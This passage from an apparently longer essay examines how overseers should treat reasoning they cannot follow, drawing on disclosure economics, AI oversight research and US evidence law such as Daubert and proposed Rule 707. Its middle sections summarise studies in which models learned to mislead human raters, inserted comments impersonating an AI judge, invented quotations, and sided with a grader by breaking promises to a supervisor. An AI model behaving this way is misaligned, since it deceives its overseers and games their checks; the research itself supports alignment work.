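In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a buyer who assumes the worst can push sellers to disclose a product's quality. In their models, only the seller knows the quality. The seller may stay silent but cannot lie, for example because the buyer can verify any claim.

Suppose the quality of hospital AI systems is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and hospitals pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no supplier publishes its test results, hospitals expect 50, so every supplier whose system rates above 50 gains by publishing. Once those suppliers publish, hospitals know that the remaining systems rate below 50 and expect 25 from them, so suppliers between 25 and 50 start publishing too. This continues until only the worst supplier has nothing to gain by publishing.

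The argument weakens if disclosure is expensive. Suppose publishing costs 10. If suppliers below some quality *c* stay silent, hospitals pay *c*/2 for a silent system, and a supplier exactly at *c* is indifferent when

c − 10 = c/2,

which gives *c* = 20. A fifth of the suppliers now stay silent, and at a cost of 50 nobody publishes. A hospital that refuses every undocumented system would then lose some good ones from suppliers who could not afford a validation study.

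It also fails if the buyer cannot understand what the seller reveals. The supplier of the sepsis system has disclosed all forty pages, but a supplier with a flawed analysis could have done the same, so the manager learns nothing from the fact of disclosure.

### Choosing how hard to be understood

Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, modelled a designer who controls both the quality of a product and, in part, how difficult it is to understand. The model runs as follows:

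1. The designer privately makes a good or a bad product, and either simplifies it or makes it more complex.
2. The consumer sees how complex the product is, but not whether the designer or the subject matter made it so.
3. The consumer studies the product and forms an impression of its quality. The impression is wrong with probability χ, which is higher for more complex products and reaches one half at most.
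4. The consumer accepts the product or takes an outside option.

The consumer wants only good products. The designer earns nothing without acceptance, and earns more from a bad product than a good one if the consumer accepts it, perhaps because bad products are cheaper to make. With *w* for the consumer's payoff and *w*₀ for the outside option, the consumer accepts when the probability that the product is good is at least

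ω = (w₀ − w(bad)) / (w(good) − w(bad)).

This is the threshold A/(A + R) from the previous section, so for the sepsis proposal it is 10/11.

If simplifying a product let the consumer judge it perfectly, designers would make only good products and always simplify them. A machine-checkable proof comes close to allowing perfect judgment. In the rest of the model, even a careful reader sometimes misjudges the product, and the designer's choice depends on what the consumer would do without reading. The table applies the hospital's threshold and assumes that the manager infers nothing from the complexity itself.

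| Manager's belief before reading | If the manager misreads 5% of proposals | If the manager misreads 20% of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 99% likely to be good | Accepts 95% of good ones and 5% of bad ones | Accepts all |
| 50% likely to be good | Accepts 95% of good ones and 5% of bad ones | Refuses all |

In both rows, the manager stops relying on the reading once the error rate passes about 9%. Above that rate, a trusting manager accepts everything, so even the supplier of a good proposal gains from writing obscurely, because a clear proposal has a small chance of being misread. A doubtful manager refuses everything that is too complex, so even the supplier of a bad proposal may write clearly and hope the manager misreads it. Between these extremes, suppliers simplify good proposals and complicate bad ones, so complexity is a warning sign of a bad proposal.

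Deferring therefore gives suppliers a reason to be obscure, while excluding gives them a reason to be clear. But neither rule works when applied without exception. If consumers accepted everything, designers would make only bad products. If consumers refused everything, designers would gain nothing from making good products, so the consumers' low opinion could prove correct. A hospital that excludes what it cannot follow will get better proposals only if a sufficiently clear one has a real chance of being accepted.

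Asriyan and colleagues also worked out how market conditions affect quality and complexity:

- When consumers need the product more, they accept more readily, and designers make more bad products. Average complexity rises because designers complicate bad products more often. If the old sepsis antibiotic began to fail, the hospital might therefore receive worse proposals just as it became readier to adopt them.
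- When a consumer who refuses one product can easily find another designer, products become better and simpler. Many earlier models predicted the opposite, because in them firms use complexity to make comparison harder.
- When designers' interests come close enough to the consumer's, products become better but also more complex, because consumers trust them more and scrutinise them less.

A longer, denser report from an AI company could thus result from weak competition or from justified trust, and the manager would need to know which. The model leaves out track records and experts to consult, and it assumes that designers know the quality of their own products. But a developer may not know whether the forty pages are right, and then disclosure cannot reveal whether they are.

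### Refusing evidence to get better evidence

The legal scholar Dale Nance applied a similar idea to trials. Lawyers often justify excluding weak evidence by saying that jurors would overrate it. Nance argued that exclusion also pressures the parties, who choose what the court sees, to offer better evidence. If a judge refuses a second-hand account of what a witness said, the party has a reason to bring the witness. Likewise, the hospital could refuse the forty pages until the supplier adds the code and a list of assumptions. This works only if better evidence exists, the party can obtain it, and the refusal leaves that party worse off.

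US credit law provides a partial test. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to complex algorithms in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (May 2022). According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a law firm's summary, the duty held even if the model was too opaque for the lender to identify the reasons. A lender therefore could not lawfully use a model to refuse applicants if it could not explain the refusals.

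The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. This removed the regulator's interpretation but did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, so the duty to give reasons remained.

The circular restated an existing duty, as the CFPB (2022) explained when announcing it, so comparing lending before and after May 2022 would not isolate how having to explain refusals affects lenders' incentives. Lenders can also comply either by switching to a model their staff understand or by keeping an opaque model and adding a program that estimates which factors mattered, and the refusal letters could look identical in both cases.

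A regulator with access to the model could test whether a lender's stated reasons are real or merely plausible. If a rejection letter cites high credit-card balances, the regulator could lower the balances in that application, change nothing else, and see whether the score improves. Results from many lenders would show how often the duty to explain produces accurate explanations, which can't be learned from the number of letters sent or how clearly they are written.

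### Training on approval

A rater's default rule affects what a model learns in training. A rater who approves any answer with no visible mistakes rewards the model for avoiding visible mistakes, which it can do by making fewer mistakes or by hiding them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which happens. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to earn human approval, usually through an automatic score that imitates it. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Afterwards, 35 people with experience of reading tasks had three minutes to judge each story answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

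Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story experiment, and by 18 points for programs. The story model had learned to pick misleading quotations or invent them. The programming model wrote less readable code that still passed the simple tests people tend to try.

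Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that bugs may account for much of this. During training, the story model usually received too little of the story to determine the answer, and the automatic score did not use the story. When they corrected one of the story experiments, accuracy rose along with the score, but they did not repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues defend the missing story as realistic, because a hurried rater would not check a long text either.

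The story experiment is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people. It is better evidence of what happens when the model cannot find the right answer and the judge cannot recognise it, because the model can then learn only to persuade.

### Training for checkability

Training against a checker can also make reasoning easier to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that people given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

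The researchers then tried a different procedure:

1. They trained a small model, the *verifier*, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using known answers.
2. They trained a large model, the *prover*, in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earned them for incorrect solutions that did.
3. They added the new solutions to the training data, trained a new verifier on them, and repeated the process.

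Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

Whether the tax is worth paying depends on how costly mistakes are and how well someone can check the legible version. With the hospital's losses of 10 and 1, adopting every proposal from an opaque system that is right 95% of the time gains, on average,

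0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45

per proposal over keeping the old protocol. Suppose that a more legible system is right only 90% of the time, but that a statistician can check its work for 0.3, passing 95% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones. The average gain is then

0.90 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.10 × 0.10 × 10 − 0.3 = 0.455.

The hospital could give up five points of accuracy and be no worse off. If both mistakes had a loss of 1, the opaque system would be clearly better: its gain would be 0.90, compared with about 0.55.

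The method also needs a verifier of a suitable size. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing budget. With a verifier a tenth that size, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. With one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but also hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a very weak verifier may be fundamentally inadequate. Their method also used an answer key, which the hospital does not have.

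A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), proposes avoiding the tax by training one model only to solve problems and a second, a "translator", to put the solutions into a checkable form. This raises no problem in mathematics, because a valid proof establishes the result however the solver found it. In the sepsis analysis, however, a translator might leave out the choice of patient records that determined the result, and every remaining step could still be correct.

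### Models that side with their grader

The 2024 experiments used models that are now far behind the most capable ones. High scores alone also cannot show why a model behaves well, because a model that tries to do what its developers intend and one that tries to get high scores from its grader behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart.

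The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The researchers used training documents because a capable model that is simply told the preferences may recognise a test and respond to that. Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

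The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average, though its strength varied between tasks.

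Models in public use have had safety training, so these percentages do not describe them. The trend still matters for the choice of default, because a model of this kind can learn the overseer's rule and act on it. If it learns that raters reject what they cannot follow, it has a reason to write steps they can follow, whether or not those steps produced the answer.

### Training with a critic

One remedy is to reward a second AI for finding faults. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), AI judges answered questions about long texts more accurately after the debaters had trained to win. Their accuracy did not improve when a consultant trained to persuade them without an opponent.

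To help, the critic has to know something the judge does not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added critics, without further training, to five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on code and logic problems. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings, where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, the judge tended to treat the objections as testimony instead of checking them, and the debate made no measurable difference.

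In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied what happens when models train on a judge's verdicts. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, that judge is an AI. The team trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems and used a weaker Gemini model, which stayed fixed during training, as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic wrote a short objection before the judge voted and was rewarded with the share of votes against the solution. The same model was trained as both solver and critic.

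Without the critic, approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two, but Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Without an answer key, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has begun to fall, and so cannot know when to stop training.

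They also tried training the solver to write short numbered steps, without a critic. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and eventually fell faster, although the format should have helped the judge. A legible layout evidently helps little if the same tricks still fool the judge. Kirchner and colleagues had better results with a verifier trained on examples of the tricks.

The researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward by casting doubt, and late in training it rarely conceded. Without a word limit, it wrote at great length and won nearly every debate, so the researchers capped its critiques at 50 to 150 words. The cap also made subtle errors harder to explain. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Allowing the solver to reply made the weakened judge more reliable, although the solver replied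 partly with capital letters and accusations.

Wells, Velja and colleagues got a less encouraging result at about the same time. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, debate made an open Qwen model more accurate on maths problems, but its critic increasingly won with spurious objections. The model had already nearly mastered the problem set, and the researchers had shortened its working, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement. The difference in set-up might explain the different results, but nobody has tested this directly.

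When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses stay much the same from one question to the next, while each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. If so, a model that learns how any fixed overseer treats confusing work can use that knowledge on other problems too.

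### How each rule can backfire

When overseers exclude work they cannot follow, they can reward an explanation that sounds right but doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. The MONA training method does not prevent this within a single step. The hospital could test for it by asking the supplier to predict which changes to the patient records would reverse the recommendation, then making those changes and rerunning the analysis. An explanation that correctly predicts the results deserves some trust, even if it is incomplete.

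Deferring to a track record rewards accuracy, which is usually what the overseer wants, but it can remove developers' incentive to make a model's reasoning clear. If hospitals buy only on accuracy, a supplier that gives up some accuracy to make its system's reasoning easier to follow loses sales to one that does not. The damage may go unnoticed until the system starts to fail and nobody can find out why. To watch for this, hospitals could give an outside statistician a few analyses from each new version, some with planted errors, and record how many of those errors the statistician finds. If that number falls while accuracy rises, the system is becoming harder to check.

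Escalating only doubtful cases can reward a model for avoiding whatever triggers a referral, though the random sample recommended earlier would expose this. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment read every solution, so the solver had no trigger to avoid. Random checks can also deter a supplier. Suppose that submitting an unsound proposal saves the supplier 1, that a failed check costs it 20 in lost business, and that the statistician fails 90% of unsound proposals and 5% of sound ones. If the hospital checks a random fraction *p*, honesty pays when

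20p × (0.90 − 0.05) > 1,

which means checking about 6% of the proposals. This deters only a supplier who knows, or could cheaply find out, that a proposal is unsound.

No experiment described here compares the three rules directly. A useful one would train three copies of the same model on problems whose answers the researchers know but the raters do not. Raters would reject the first copy's answers when they could not follow them, accept the second's unless they found an error, and send the third's to an expert when in doubt. New judges, whose ratings had not been used in training, would then assess all three copies.

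If the first copy solved more problems than the second, and the new judges caught more of its errors, exclusion would have produced better explanations. If the original raters found the first copy easier to follow but the new judges caught no more of its errors, it would have learned only to look clear. The deciding measure for the third copy would be the share of its wrong answers that still reached the expert at the end of training.

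Evidence about developers will have to come from real purchases, since companies may take years to respond to a rule. If some hospital groups demanded checkable analyses earlier than others, researchers could compare what the same suppliers sold to each group, including the price, the error rate and how many planted errors an outside reader could find.

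## How courts treat evidence that judges cannot follow

For a century, American courts have needed a default rule for handling reasoning that judges cannot check. They have moved from deferring to scientific fields towards making judges examine the science themselves. Researchers have also tested whether judges and jurors can tell good science from bad.

### From the field's verdict to the judge's

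James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted the jury to hear about a lie-detector test based on his blood pressure. The trial judge refused. In *Frye v. United States* (1923) the appeals court agreed, because the technique had not gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Under this test a judge can rule on a method without following it. The judge defers to the field if its specialists accept the method, and otherwise excludes the evidence.

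The outcome of the *Frye* test depends on which field the judge consults. The court in *Frye* looked to physiologists and psychologists, but lie detector operators might well have vouched for the device. Critics of Cheng's consensus rule later raised the same problem. The *Frye* test also excludes good methods until specialists accept them.

Some states still use *Frye*, and a Washington State judge applied it to AI in 2024. Lawyers for Joshua Puloka, who faced murder charges, offered a phone video that an expert had sharpened with AI software. The judge excluded the sharpened version, partly because forensic video analysts had not accepted the technique. The original recording was still available to the court.

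In federal courts, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) replaced *Frye*. Two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. The Supreme Court held that the judge must decide whether an expert's method is reliable, and suggested what to consider: whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that govern its use, and whether the field accepts it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist feared that this would turn judges into amateur scientists, and wrote that he was at a loss to know what the majority meant by a theory's "falsifiability". The appeals court then applied the new test to the families' experts, and the families still lost.

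*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerned the step from data to conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician who smoked, blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on a study in which researchers injected infant mice with massive doses and the mice developed a different cancer. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if only the expert's say-so connects it to the data. It also told appeals courts to overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion, so opposite rulings on the same science can both stand. Two years later, in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael*, the Court held that judges must also screen testimony from experts who rely on technical skill or experience.

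*Joiner* poses a problem for opaque AI. A system that outputs only "these two voices match" provides an unsupported assertion, unless someone can show from test results that such outputs are usually right.

These requirements appear in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which the judiciary amended in 2023. The amended rule requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets them. Before the amendment, many courts left these questions to the jury, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group that represents corporate defendants, reviewed 1,059 federal rulings from 2020 and reported that about two thirds did not mention the more-likely-than-not standard. That figure probably overstates the problem, because judges can apply a standard without citing it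 and LCJ's members benefit when courts screen experts more strictly.

Appeals courts have taken the change seriously. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), one held that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favour of admitting expert evidence. It upheld the exclusion of testimony from a doctor who blamed a weedkiller for a patient's cancer without reliably ruling out obesity as the cause. A judge could find that gap without training in toxicology. Rulings alone cannot show whether judges have sorted evidence more accurately since 2023, because they seldom reveal which experts were right.

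### The rule that would cover machines

Rule 702 applies to an expert who relies on AI, but it is unclear whether it applies to AI output presented without one. For example, a police officer might run a facial recognition program without knowing how it works, then testify that it identified the defendant.

In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1, with the Justice Department against, to publish a proposed Rule 707 for comment, according to *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer. The proposed text, which *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces, covered machine-generated evidence that a party offered without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The output of "simple scientific instruments" was exempt.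 Proskauer gives the committee's example of an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline in February 2026. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) warned that the rule would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence, and other critics thought it would let parties avoid calling an expert.

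People also disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. In testimony for a January hearing (U.S. Courts, 2026), a witness reported finding no case in which anyone had tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The Justice Department argued that existing rules were enough. But Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported warnings from both civil and criminal lawyers that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that her colleagues were seeing such evidence.

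Both accounts could be accurate. A search of published rulings finds only evidence that somebody challenged, and a defence lawyer who does not realise that a chart came from an AI tool will not challenge it. Software can also be put to new uses under the same name. Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, gave the example of Cellebrite, which police use to copy data from phones. Copying is fairly mechanical, but using the software to work out who is a "key contact" is the kind of analysis an expert would normally have to defend.

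### When nobody can explain the system

Under the committee's draft note to judges, if nobody can explain a system's results, the judge should in most cases find that the party offering the output has not shown the method to be reliable. The party may overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) had already set out similar wording in its report on a November meeting.

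The draft therefore excludes the evidence by default, though a track record can overcome the exclusion. Jurs and DeVito would not allow that exception for undecipherable systems. The draft is still stricter than simply deferring to a track record, since a party normally needs an expert to present the tests.

The note does not define a low error rate, and no single figure would suit every use. Suppose a face-matching program wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of strangers. If police compare a photograph with a million faces, they can expect about ten false matches. Even if the program also finds the culprit, he will be one of about eleven people matched, so each of them has, on average, about a one-in-eleven chance of being the culprit. A match would be much stronger evidence if police had already identified one suspect by other means and compared only that person's face.

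In January 2026, while the proposal was still out for comment, people discussing such systems brought up trained sniffer dogs. Nobody can explain exactly how a dog recognises cocaine, yet courts let police rely on its alerts. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a dog's certification or performance in training can justify searching a vehicle, even without complete field records. Justice Elena Kagan explained that field records can mislead because they don't show the drugs a dog missed, and an apparent false alarm may be a correct response to a lingering smell. A controlled test is a better measure because the examiner knows where the drugs are.

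This is a good argument for validation studies, but a dog's training and certification can be a poor guide to how the team will perform once the handler expects to find something. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011), 18 dogs and their handlers searched rooms that contained no drugs or explosives. The researchers told the handlers that the rooms might contain target scents and that red paper marked some of the locations. Handlers reported at least one alert in 123 of 144 searches. The researchers could not tell whether the dogs were responding to their handlers or the handlers were reporting alerts that never happened. An investigator who tells an AI system whom the police suspect could distort its answer in a similar way, so a validation study should include the people who will use the system.

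A dog's alert also leads to an easy check. The officer opens the boot of the car and usually finds out whether the dog was right, so relying on the alert is closer to escalating than to deferring. An AI's conclusion at trial, by contrast, may settle the question, and no comparable search can show whether two voices belong to the same person.

### The 2026 redraft

At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee had three revised versions of Rule 707 to consider. The first would always require an expert to establish that the AI was reliable. The second would normally require one, but would let the judge accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies, in exceptional circumstances. The third would also require an expert at the trial itself, so that the other side had someone to question.

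Members preferred the second version. It applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated, and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It also requires the party to give reasonable notice, so that opponents have a fair chance to respond. Facts that courts already accept without proof are exempt, and the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, gave distances from Google Maps as an example.

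Under this version, a judge who cannot follow the system would normally rely on an expert who can explain how it "reliably produced" the evidence. The expert may not have to explain every step inside the system, since the draft note still allows for systems that nobody can explain. For a neural network, the expert might describe the training data, the tests and the conditions under which the system fails. Requiring an expert is therefore less demanding than requiring transparency, and the best current systems could plausibly meet the requirement.

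The jury would not necessarily hear from that expert. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asked whether anyone could properly test admitted AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The draft note suggests that judges consider warning jurors that machines make mistakes and that an output is not necessarily reliable just because a machine produced it.

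Accounts differ on whether Rule 707 is still under consideration. The version published in 2025 will not be adopted, because the committee agreed that its revisions were substantial enough to need another round of public comment. The committee chose not to start one in May, but agreed unanimously to discuss the revised version with AI specialists and practising lawyers in the autumn. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

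The committee met in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes its opening panel, which was about deepfakes, the subject of a companion draft rule. A law professor's abstract that appeared online the same day said the federal proposal "did not survive its public comment period". Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports only that officials are edging towards shelving the AI rules.

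Rule 707 is better described as under study, with doubtful prospects, than as dead, because none of this amounts to a formal decision to abandon it. The minutes of the Boston meeting will be better evidence than any of these accounts. Meanwhile, judges have to apply the existing rules to AI.

### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School wrote the abstract and has proposed an alternative, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He agrees that there is a gap, because no rule squarely stops an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would usually keep it out, because witnesses generally may not repeat what someone else told them. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts would then exclude these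 statements by default but could admit some under the rule's many exceptions.

The committee had considered hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, which is impossible with an AI. Bellin's scheme would therefore depend heavily on the exceptions, some of which could be easier to satisfy than Rule 707. Under the exception for routine business records, for example, the opponent must show that a record is untrustworthy. If that exception applied unchanged to the hospital's sepsis system, the system's logged outputs might reach a jury without a validation study. The proposal's advantage is that judges already know the hearsay rules well, which is less clearly true of error rates.

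### Can judges and jurors spot bad science?

*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges. About nine in ten thought gatekeeping was an appropriate job for a judge. But when asked what the *Daubert* factors meant, only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates. Roughly seven in ten understood peer review, and eight in ten understood general acceptance.

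Judges thus did best on the two factors that depend on other experts' approval, and worst on the two that require them to think about how a method could fail. Some may have understood the idea of a testable theory without being able to define "falsifiability" on the spot. That explanation is less plausible for error rates, which are central to the Rule 707 draft. The survey is 25 years old, and judges may have improved since, but *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), a survey of federal judges, reports that most have not been offered training in AI.

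*The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations of psychological science* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000) tested whether judges notice flaws in research, which is different from being able to define a term. The researchers sent 144 Florida judges a description of a sexual harassment case in which an expert wanted to testify about her own study. Some judges read about a sound study. In other versions, the study lacked a control group, did not separate two possible causes, or used an assistant whose expectations could have influenced the participants. The researchers also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the study.

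Only 17% of the judges would have admitted the testimony, and neither the flaws nor the peer review made a reliable difference. The judges mostly avoided false acceptances, but they made false rejections by excluding sound studies about as often as flawed ones. However, the low admission rate makes any effect of the flaws or peer review harder to detect, and the judges had no lawyer to point out the missing control group, as they would at a real hearing.

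Jurors did only slightly better in a similar test. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) gave 248 people eligible for jury service a written account of a court case in which an expert's study was either sound or had one of the same kinds of flaw. They rated the study lower when it lacked a control group, but not when it had either of the other two flaws. A missing control group is probably easier to notice because the reader can ask "compared with what?" without knowing any psychology.

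People who cannot judge the content of expert testimony have to rely on something else, such as the expert's credentials. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a videotaped trial about whether PCBs had made the plaintiff ill. They varied how complicated the expert's language was and how impressive his credentials were. Better credentials made the testimony more persuasive when it was complicated, but had little effect when it was simple and jurors relied on what the expert said. The experiment supports Brewer's argument that jurors facing scientific disputes fall back on cues such as credentials, at least when the testimony is hard to understand.

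Such cues can also count against an expert. Cooper and Neuhaus (2000) found that mock jurors distrusted highly paid experts who testified often, mainly when the testimony was complicated. Jurors may trust an AI system as they would an expert from a famous university, or distrust it as they would a highly paid, frequent witness. Studies of human witnesses cannot settle which, but they do suggest that an overseer's opinion of the AI company will matter more the less the overseer understands the AI's reasoning.

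Another experiment bears more directly on the choice between methods and track records. Koehler, Schweitzer and colleagues (2016) varied what they told mock jurors about a forensic technique and the examiner who used it. The jurors responded to the examiner's experience but not to whether the technique had been scientifically tested. This is discouraging for a rule that relies on validation studies, although under Rule 707 the judge would consider those studies before any juror did.

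### Did stricter gatekeeping change anything?

These experiments measure individual judgment, but other researchers have looked for effects of *Daubert* in court records. Dixon and Gill (2001), at RAND, analysed 399 federal opinions in civil cases from 1980 to mid-1999. After *Daubert*, judges examined reliability more closely and excluded a larger share of the evidence that parties challenged, though that share fell again later in the 1990s. Dixon and Gill thought lawyers might have adapted by offering better evidence or by not calling weak experts.

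That would be the effect supporters of exclusion hope for, but judges could also have become less strict, and the opinions alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Many admissibility rulings have no written opinion. The study also could not establish whether the excluded evidence was wrong.

Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, tested whether litigants behaved as if the choice of rule mattered. A defendant sued in state court can sometimes move the case to federal court, where *Daubert* applies. If *Daubert* is tougher on plaintiffs' experts, defendants in *Frye* states have a reason to move their cases, and that reason disappears when their state switches to *Daubert*. Cheng and Yoon compared New York, which kept *Frye*, with Connecticut, which switched in 1997. They found that the switch had no significant effect on how often defendants moved their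 cases, and national data gave a similar result.

The two studies are compatible, because *Daubert* may have made judges everywhere more suspicious of weak science, including those who formally still applied *Frye*. If so, the attention the decision drew to bad science mattered more than the wording of the test. But defendants move cases for many reasons, so the measure could miss a modest difference.

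Courts have also screened experts unevenly. Risinger (2000), in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, found that civil defendants usually won their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants almost always lost their challenges to prosecution experts. Prosecution experts may be better on average, but courts admitted much of their work for decades before anyone had properly measured its accuracy.

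### Forensic methods that courts had long admitted

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed methods that compare patterns, such as fingerprints and marks on bullets. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, asked for "black-box" studies, in which many examiners compare samples whose true source the researchers know. Researchers can then measure how often examiners are wrong without knowing how the examiners reach their conclusions. PCAST held that neither long experience nor acceptance within the profession could replace these studies.

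The results varied widely:

| Method | What PCAST concluded |
|---|---|
| DNA from one person, or a simple mixture of two | Valid |
| Fingerprints | Valid, but false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in another |
| Matching bullets to a gun | Not yet established: only one suitable study, in which the error rate could be as high as 1 in 46 |
| Bite marks | Not valid, and unlikely ever to become so |

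The error rates in the table are upper limits that allow for chance, so the true rates were probably lower. Even so, fingerprint examiners had long told juries that their method was practically infallible. Courts had also accepted bite-mark evidence since the 1970s, although examiners could not consistently agree on whether an injury was a bite.

Hair comparison had gone wrong in a similar way. In 2015 the FBI reported on 268 trials in which its examiners had given hair testimony that helped the prosecution. In 96% of them, the examiners had claimed more than the science could support.

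This history shows a serious problem with deferring to a field. Judges asked whether examiners accepted the method, and the examiners did. Later courts cited earlier ones, so each ruling looked like further support even though no one had done any new testing. *Daubert* should have helped, since it tells judges to consider error rates, but most judges kept admitting the evidence. The Justice Department declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations on what evidence prosecutors should use.

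The same history supports relying on track records. Testing revealed the weakness of bite-mark analysis, and better explanations from examiners would not have, because they already had explanations. Test results still need careful reading. Later studies of bullet matching reported low error rates, but critics object that examiners could answer "inconclusive" on hard samples without it counting as an error. An AI system that is allowed to decline to answer raises the same problem, so a hospital should ask how often it declined as well as how often it was wrong.

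### Judges overriding an algorithm

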